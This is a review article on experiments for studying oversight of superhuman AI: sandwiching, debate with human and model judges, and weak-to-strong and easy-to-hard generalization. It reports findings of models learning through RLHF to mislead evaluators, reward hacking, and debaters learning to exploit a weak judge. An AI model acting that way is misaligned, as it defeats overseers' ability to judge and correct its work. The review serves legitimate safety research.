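# Weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and sandwiching experiments: how three designs for studying superhuman oversight were copied, and what the copies found

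## Why oversight of superhuman AI is studied by analogy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of training AI models well with a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for a harder problem, supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more reviewers helps when oversight is scarce, but it doesn't help much if none of them can tell good work from bad.

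Nobody can yet directly test how people would supervise superhuman AI, so researchers build analogy experiments, which are present-day experiments that resemble that future problem. Three designs have attracted many imitators: sandwiching, weak-to-strong generalization and easy-to-hard generalization. All three start from the way developers train models now.

### How human judgment enters training

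Developers build a large language model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the first stage and the one that takes the most computing power. During pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on more deliberately chosen examples, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. These examples often carry labels, which are the answers the trainer treats as correct. A label can be as simple as "true" or "false" beside a statement, or a mark showing which of two replies is better.

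Many of those labels come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to rate or compare a model's answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can grade far more answers than people have time to read.

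Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but often the aim is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3 and health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user would. Much of the hope in this field rests on models having such unused abilities, because a supervisor would need to have a skill to teach it but might need less expertise to draw it out.

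### Where the judgment fails

RLHF works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, three quantities diverge: an answer's correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the score from a reward model that imitates such people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the three. Developers want correct answers but train on the score. If reviewers tend to approve wrong answers that sound assured, the reward model will score those answers highly too, and training will produce more of them. Wen and colleagues reported this outcome in an experiment with human evaluators, although Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious faults in the setup, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

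*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence that people miss errors in work that looks finished. Its 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, completed small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that got past the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

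However, the study mostly shows people failing to check for defects that they, or someone more skilled, could have found. Each task involved a single function, and participants who fixed the error spent almost twice as long as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small.

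Extra time and skill may no longer be enough to check the work of a superhuman model. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it were honest.

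### Why a direct experiment is impossible

In their 2023 announcement of *Weak-to-strong generalization*, OpenAI's researchers wrote of supervising superhuman AI, "We cannot directly study this problem today". One reason, given by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. That reason weakens as models improve, and it already no longer applied in narrow domains. Cotra pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. But AlphaGo Zero needed no human overseer, because the rules of Go determine who won. People don't need to judge a system's work where an automatic check like this exists.

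The other reason, which will not weaken, is that when a model does work that no person can evaluate and no automatic check covers, an experimenter has no way to grade whether the supervision succeeded. If the experimenter could score the work, they could also have supervised the model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that correct labels will not be available for such tasks, and say that they use correct labels only for scientific and evaluation purposes. Researchers also have no record of real use to study instead, since according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

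Any substitute therefore needs an imperfect supervisor, a model more capable than that supervisor, and correct answers that the experimenter has but the supervisor doesn't. If the supervisor is fully competent, the experiment is ordinary training. If the model is no more capable than the supervisor, a poor result reflects the model's limits and provides little evidence about the supervision. If the correct answers leak into training, the researchers have just trained a model on good labels. Cotra, replying to a commenter on her essay, endorsed a strict version of this last condition, under which no data from the experts may enter training at all.

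"More capable" here means that the model has the ability to do better than its supervisor, even if it doesn't show that ability when simply asked. An experiment on elicitation is only interesting if the model has some ability that simply asking doesn't bring out.

### Three stand-ins for the future supervisor

Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to "practice the thing we eventually want to be good at". Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and the result is graded only at the end, by experts or against an existing answer key. The non-experts stand in for all of humanity at a future time when no one is expert enough to consult.

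In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Researchers train this model, the weak supervisor, and use it to label new examples. They then train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the incorrect ones, and test whether it outperforms the weak supervisor.

Easy-to-hard generalization experiments use reliable labels, but only for easy problems, and then test the model on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used questions ranging from third-grade science to college level. A person who can judge problems reliably only up to a certain level of difficulty stands in for the future supervisor.

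The last two designs model different handicaps. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) contrast them in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. A weak supervisor labels the hard problems unreliably, while in their own design people supervise the easy problems reliably and leave the hard ones unlabeled. Real overseers of superhuman systems seem likely to face both handicaps at once.

### What a copy keeps and what it changes

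A design becomes a template when other people can hold part of it fixed and vary the rest. In the weak-to-strong case the fixed parts are the two roles, a comparison between three models, and a metric. The comparison takes in the weak supervisor, the strong student, and the same strong model trained on correct labels, which researchers call the strong ceiling. The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

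PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student gained nothing over its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the ceiling. Burns and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-4 family, listed among the design's advantages that it works with any pair of weak and strong models and any task, and that it gives results quickly because it needs no human participants. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) keeps the same roles and metric, but uses a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion, and has copies of Claude choose the training methods.

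The fixed parts can also change, and then similar-looking numbers are no longer comparable. Hase and colleagues measure Supervision Gap Recovered, which has the same form as PGR but uses the strong model's score without task training as the baseline, instead of a weaker model's score. This was reasonable because in their experiments an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one, but it can change the result considerably. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model 70%, the trained student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student has recovered three quarters of the gap if the baseline is the weak supervisor, but only half if it is the untrained strong model.

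Sun and colleagues chose to report plain accuracy instead of either ratio. Some of their models trained only on easier problems beat models trained on the full range of difficulty, so the latter's performance was not the ceiling it was supposed to be. Reporting accuracy was sensible, but it leaves three groups with related questions and no shared scale for their results.

### Reproduction and extension

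A reproduction repeats a design to check its result, while an extension changes the models, the task or the method to learn something new. The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment involves both and shows why neither is enough alone.

Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the version with a general-purpose reward model, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% after it, while the model became no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code for this version without human evaluators and reproduced the simulated result, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

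But Chandna and colleagues noticed that their trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to code that cut the stories short. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. Chandna and colleagues then restored the full text, which required a newer model that could take longer inputs, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

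The cause of the reversal is less clear than it first appears. When Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but doesn't by itself explain why the first model got worse. They also didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other versions with corrections, so the measured effect on people is in doubt but hasn't been refuted.

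A reproduction that uses shared code can repeat the original's bugs along with its result. But if Chandna and colleagues had only swapped in a newer model, they would have had a conflicting number and little idea why it differed.

### Five tests of cumulative findings

An experimental design that is easy to vary will produce many papers, but their number alone is weak evidence that anybody has learned more. Findings accumulate to the extent that they pass the following tests.

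1. Other groups reproduce the result. This counts for most when they write their own code, for the reason just given.

2. Later work finds the conditions under which the result fails. A method that helps on one task and not on another is only a pair of data points until somebody works out which difference between the tasks matters. Burns and colleagues left a puzzle of this sort themselves, with fairly strong results on language tasks, poor ones on reward modeling, and no explanation.

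3. Later work corrects or explains earlier work. Correction means tracing a result to a flaw, as Chandna and colleagues set out to do. Explanation means an account of why a result occurs that is specific enough to predict the next one.

4. Researchers carry better methods forward and compare them on common ground. A new method should face the best previous one, with the same models, tasks and metric. If every paper beats only the original baseline, a reader can't tell whether the tenth method improves on the second.

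5. Findings hold outside the setup. Anthropic supplies a cautionary case: the best method from its 2026 experiment reached a PGR of 0.97 on the small models but gave no statistically significant improvement when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure. They thought the limits of an early trial might be to blame. The outside case that matters most, people supervising a model that surpasses all of them, is out of reach for the reasons above, but researchers can try nearer ones, such as unfamiliar tasks, much larger models, or human supervisors in place of small models. Cotra described herself as very unsure what work would look like once no human reference remained. Her starting assumption was that techniques which had worked across several domains, with the experts kept out, stood a good chance of continuing to work.

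## Sandwiching: non-experts overseeing a model that knows more

Cotra's proposal is called sandwiching because the model sits between experts, who can do the task, or at least judge it, better than the model does, and non-experts, who can't reliably do either. In the version she described in 2021, researchers first train the model on demonstrations and feedback from the experts, which shows how good it can become. They then look for a procedure that lets the non-experts train it to the same standard. Any remaining shortfall comes from having only non-experts as supervisors.

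In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers would train a model to write short functions, and people who can't program would then try to train one that does as well. In another, supervisors fluent in either English or French, with at most a dictionary for the other language, would train a model to translate between the two. Cotra expected these supervisors to need help. Models might explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers for them, or researchers might split a hard judgment among many people. A sandwiching experiment tests these aids, and she wanted ones that would carry over to other subjects.

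### Criteria and a worked example

Under the published criteria, a good sandwiching project needs a trustworthy way to grade the outcome and a model capable of outperforming its supervisors, as any such analogy experiment does. Ordinary methods, such as training on the non-experts' unaided ratings, must also leave room for improvement, and researchers need a plausible plan for doing better.

Ordinary methods should leave room for improvement because the supervision is poor, not because the model is too weak for the task. Ideally, a larger model trained on the same poor ratings would do no better. If it did much better, researchers could fix most of the problem by waiting for a larger model.

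Suppose a model has to answer questions about a long document. It has the whole text, but each supervisor sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). One plan uses three models. Researchers train the first on the supervisors' ratings to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, the second to search the document for the snippet the first is most likely to accept as support, and the third to choose the answer with the best supporting evidence.

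The plan can fail when a snippet misleads out of context. If the question is whether a character knew about a letter, the search might turn up a line in which she hides it. The supervisors would accept this as proof without seeing the later scene, which reveals that she mistook the letter for a bill.

This project meets some of the criteria better than others. Grading is easy, because people who read the entire document can check the answers. But the model's advantage is artificial, because the supervisors could understand the text if they had access to it. There may also be little room for improvement. A model that already answers questions about shorter documents might do nearly as well without special supervision as with it, and a larger model would probably do better still.

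### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, with two simplifications. Participants talked to a finished model instead of training it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The researchers argued that success would still be important, because if people can reliably get correct answers from a model by talking to it, developers can probably use those answers to train it later.

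The participants answered multiple-choice questions from two existing collections. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and many require specialized knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a QuALITY story in full.

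A contractor recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then another 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and reset the conversation. After choosing an answer and stating their confidence, they saw the correct answer.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
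| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four assisted people, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant beat the best result from the model alone by about 10 points on both tasks. They remained well short of the expert figures, although Bowman and colleagues didn't test any experts. The MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

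Some of the gain came from tactics the participants described in their notes. On MMLU they learned to ask for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. They also asked the assistant whether each option was true or false, resetting it between questions, to catch contradictions. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

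### Overconfidence and other problems

With the assistant, people's average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. Overconfidence was worse on the answers they were surest of. When the weighted vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

Participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy better with the assistant than without it on QuALITY, but worse on MMLU. One plausible reason is that the QuALITY participants could check a quotation against the story, while the MMLU participants had no source except the assistant.

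One MMLU conversation shows how careful questioning can fail. The participant was asked which leadership style made people most productive in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others. The participant reset the assistant and asked about the options one at a time, as recommended. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership, then authoritarian leadership, and said that the democratic groups had been the most productive. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Cross-examination catches a model that contradicts itself, but this model made the same mistake nearly every time.

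Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group of five because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the model. Someone who knows more than the model isn't a non-expert, so this was defensible, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answers, which let them learn which tactics worked. A real supervisor of superhuman AI wouldn't have this feedback, but it seems to have made little difference here, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

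Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalyzed the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation of the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The difference was larger in a replication dataset from the same team, 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating the model's claims, but it would stop working once models knew everything their supervisors knew.

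The evidence for this is only suggestive, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern whatever their strategy. Conversation length also had no relation to accuracy on QuALITY, where assisted people did just as well.

### Debate with human judges

In the 2022 experiment, people had to think of their own questions. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives them more structure. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Debate suits sandwiching because one side has to argue for a wrong answer, so the judge faces misleading arguments even from a normally honest model.

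The earliest tests with people found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used human writers in place of AI debaters. The writers read a QuALITY story and argued briefly for either a correct or an incorrect answer, with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some saw the quotations and the arguments, some only the quotations, and some neither. Workers did best with the quotations alone and worst with neither.

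A possible explanation was that the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the faults in the other's argument. The same group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They had professional writers add counter-arguments, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time. With the opposing arguments they scored 72.8%, and with the counter-arguments as well 72.2%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and they gave no sign that debate helped.

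Two later studies, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, found that debate did help. They used the same kind of reading questions, but only the debaters could see the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the gain comes from finding evidence and not from better checking of arguments. This fits the earlier failures, in which Parrish's judges already had the story and the quotations, so the arguments could add little and took time to read.

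The standard of comparison changed too. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving judges the same evidence without arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right in exactly half of the cases. A judge who believes every consultant will score 50%. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. Debate can beat consultancy by a wide margin even if it's no better than giving the judge only the evidence.

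Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) show in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* how much debate's measured advantage depends on the baseline. On the questions they classed as hard, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 56.7% after hearing one consultant, and 62.0% under double consultancy, in which judges hear a consultant for each answer but the two don't respond to each other. More than half of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% for debate, 82.2% for double consultancy and 73.5% for a single consultant, so nearly all of the advantage came from hearing both sides.

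### Human studies since 2025

If a developer simply asks a model for an answer, the model gives the one it favors, which is usually right, instead of being assigned the wrong side half the time. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it's a much harder baseline to beat. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will score 75%, so an oversight method is useful only if it catches some of the errors without rejecting too many correct answers.

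Recchia and colleagues built two studies around this harder standard. They chose law, Lojban (a constructed language), and medicine or surgery, so that participants would rarely know an answer that the model didn't. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four two-option questions, three of which it had answered correctly beforehand. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The 2022 result therefore didn't carry over to questions that people knew little about, even though the participants had received the earlier participants' tactics as advice. Half of them also read an argument from the model for each option before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that wasn't significant. In an exploratory analysis, though, those who had read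 the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, while 75% of GPT-4's answers were correct. A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%.

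Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms three true statements in a faulty argument may then trust its conclusion. This is a problem for sandwiching in general, because supervisors will often know or be able to guess the model's answer. However, experts judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to help, so the study was a weak test of how much good guidance could help.

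The most recent human evidence is more favorable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated them, and 507 people took part in five conditions. Each person chose a statement before and after seeing one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

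The size of the gain should be read with some caution because the debate group started below the 50% it would have scored by guessing between the two options. If the debates had only made these people forget their mistaken beliefs and guess, they would still have gained almost 9 of the 16 points. The final score, which is modest, is better evidence. A separate group that answered a related question after the debate scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly above chance.

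Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Votes weighted by confidence were correct 65.3% of the time, the best result in the study, and a weighted vote had also been best in 2022. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Judges were still overconfident, and those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

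All of these experiments use questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas Cotra had in mind advice, summaries and other work with no simple measure of success. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to a task closer to these. A non-expert user wants a piece of software but can't fully specify it or reliably check the result. Experts then evaluate how closely the outcome matches what the user intended.

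### Time, cost and artificial sandwiching

Human studies are slow and expensive. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study earned $17.50 per question, or $840 each for the full set. For 106 people, that comes to about $89,000 in basic pay and, at 20 minutes a question, about 1,700 hours of research. Their first study was cheaper, at £18.16 per person, but participants spent a median of 36 minutes on the tutorial and follow-up tests and only 29 on the questions. The workers in the 90-second debate experiment earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and had little time to think.

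Twenty minutes is a long time for an overseer to spend on one two-option question if a model can produce thousands of answers in that time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on how people could keep up with AI output at that scale, such as when AI systems write the code and run the experiments for a research project.

In 2022 Bowman considered whether a weaker language model could play the non-expert, a question he had heard repeatedly while visiting Anthropic. He called this artificial sandwiching. Experiments with people usually took several weeks to set up, and each question took participants at least tens of minutes. With a model in their place, researchers could try out a new procedure in a few hours. They could also use any task that the weaker model couldn't do alone, including ones that people find easy.

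Bowman saw a problem besides realism with using a weaker model in place of the human overseer. If the two models differ only in ability and their aims don't conflict, the weaker one should simply ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, which leaves nothing to oversee. Researchers have to add the conflict themselves, for instance by telling the stronger model to defend a false answer. Debate naturally includes such a conflict, which may be part of why so much of the work with model judges uses it. Bowman still planned to prioritize experiments with people, since real oversight would involve them. Weak-to-strong training also replaces the human with a weaker model, but that model never questions the stronger one.

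The savings are real. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

### Weaker models as judges

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran the first wide-ranging comparison with weak models as judges, on tasks including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge model for the answer unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate could also lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

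Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which one side defends the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent overall advantage. Judges did better with debate than with open consultancy when the stronger model's preferred answer was wrong, and worse when it was right.

Elasky and colleagues have since worked out a more specific condition. In their experiments, a stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another instance of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden evidence. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

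They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although the gain in one of these fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

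Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One of the unsuccessful judges, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With a critic, it often summarized the critique instead of working on the problem. This resembles how people defer to a confident assistant, but the evidence comes from a review of sampled transcripts and doesn't establish why the judge checked less.

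Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. But the condition can be measured before anyone relies on a debate and, unlike the results of most earlier studies, it predicts where debate should fail.

The results of Carro and colleagues are harder to interpret because their model judges often answered correctly before any debate. The five commercial models started with accuracies between about 85% and 93%, whereas people started near 50%, so these models were hardly non-experts and had little room to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

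To create a fairer starting point, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a general belief about each topic, true in half the cases and false in the other half. This lowered initial accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, both statistically significant, while three other commercial models showed no significant change. The "do not" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some models may have been weighing two instructions instead of revising a belief.

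Researchers have also begun to train models on the verdicts of such debates. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite an experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### How far the results can be compared

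The studies share some terms and a few datasets, but they otherwise differ too much for a reader to rank the methods. Several use QuALITY, but some give the judge 90 seconds with the story, some give five minutes, and some don't show it at all. Some experiments compare debate with no help, some with a consultant who is wrong half the time, and some with a consultant who chooses its own answer. Elasky and colleagues decline to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones because the protocols, tasks and judges differ. Similar methods can also give different results. Carro and colleagues gave model judges prior beliefs in much the same way as a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, but their judges came close to human accuracy, while the model judges with assigned personas in Rahman's study outperformed people.

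Still, two findings recur across different tasks. One is that seeing the case against an answer helps mainly when the answer is wrong. This was true of people in Recchia and colleagues' first study and of weak model judges in Kenton and colleagues' work. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the critic cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. Kenton and colleagues' judges, however, became less accurate when the model was right.

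The other finding is that further rounds of argument add little. Arnesen and colleagues found judges equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and that rebuttals changed few verdicts. Counter-arguments didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' experiment either, but neither had the first arguments. If this holds up, a single independent critique would be a more efficient form of oversight than a full debate, at least for judging individual answers. Longer debates may still be useful during training, which these comparisons didn't test.

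The most important comparison for human oversight is still missing. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues have since reported a method that beats open consultancy, but with models as judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges, but their consultant argued for an assigned answer.

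## Weak-to-strong generalization: the design and the first results

A weak-to-strong experiment tests what a stronger model learns from a weak supervisor's labels. The supervisor only supplies those labels, whereas in a sandwiching experiment the supervisor can question the model before deciding what to believe.

When Burns and colleagues published this design in December 2023, there were good reasons to expect the student either to imitate its weak supervisor or to outperform it. Fine-tuning trains the student to predict the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so even a capable student might learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. But a large pretrained model has probably already learned a good deal about the task. If so, the labels only have to indicate which task is meant, and labels that are wrong 30% of the time may be good enough for that. In a talk previewing the results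 that week, Burns said he had conflicting intuitions about which effect would prevail.

### The procedure

The experiment needs a dataset with known answers and three training runs.

1. Researchers split the dataset in half and fine-tune the weak supervisor, a small pretrained model, on the first half, using the correct labels.
2. They run it on the second half and keep its predictions as the weak labels.
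3. They fine-tune the strong student, a large pretrained model, on the weak labels.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels for the strong ceiling.
5. They test all three models on new examples, grade them against the correct answers, and compute PGR.

The split matters because a model tends to do better on examples it has trained on. If the supervisor labeled its own training data, those labels would be more accurate than the ones it gives to new examples. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept items that shared a question or passage in the same half. On the language tasks, they also used soft labels, which give the supervisor's probabilities ("70% likely to be true") instead of just "true" or "false".

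The models in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" all shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this series with roughly GPT-2's ability, not GPT-2 itself.

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, which a real supervisor of superhuman AI couldn't do. To limit the effect on their results, they tuned their settings only on the smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 for the final tests.

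Two years later, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still started from the same three models, metric and confidence loss (an added training term explained below).

### How to read PGR, and when not to trust it

PGR is (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6, or 60%.

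If the supervisor instead scores 78% and the ceiling is still 80%, the gap is only two points, so each point of student accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. A student at 79% has a PGR of 0.5, one at 80% has a PGR of 1, and one at 77% has a PGR of −0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, one point is ten questions, and luck can easily shift a score by that much, so the three students might be equally good.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report similar PGRs for two students that fell below their supervisors by very different amounts. On grade-school math problems, the weak supervisor scored 11.6%, the student 9.2% and the ceiling 12.6%, for a PGR of about −2.4. On a set of ethics questions, with a different supervisor, the scores were 79.0%, 60.5% and 86.5%. PGR was again about −2.4, although the student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor,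 compared with 2.4 points in math. In another comparison, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%, so there was no gap to recover, and they marked PGR as invalid.

A tiny gap can also distort an average, because it can produce a ratio large enough to outweigh all the others. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the same kind of ratio to probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One method has a ratio of −7.01 on questions about capital cities, while nine of its other ten ratios lie between 0.48 and 0.96. The eleven ratios average about −0.2, but the table gives an overall figure of 0.66, calculated by averaging the underlying scores first and then taking one ratio. Burns and colleagues dealt with the problem by reporting the median across their language datasets.

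PGR is also hard to compare between supervisors, because a better supervisor raises the starting point and so shrinks the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR across weak models gave no meaningful insight, and reported test accuracy instead. PGR is most informative when the gap is wide and the paper also reports the three scores used to calculate it.

### Results on three kinds of task

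The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned every item into a yes-or-no question. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into separate items, each asking the model whether one proposed answer was correct. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels, which the researchers call the naive method, did best on these tasks. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is more encouraging for human oversight, because models will improve while human supervisors stay much the same.

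The paper is not entirely clear about how well the naive method did at the widest gap between supervisor and student. Its introduction gives "about half" as the typical recovery when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, but a later passage gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Both passages report nearly 80% with the confidence loss, so they seem to describe the same pair of models. The improvement from the confidence loss looks much larger if the naive method recovered about 25% rather than half.

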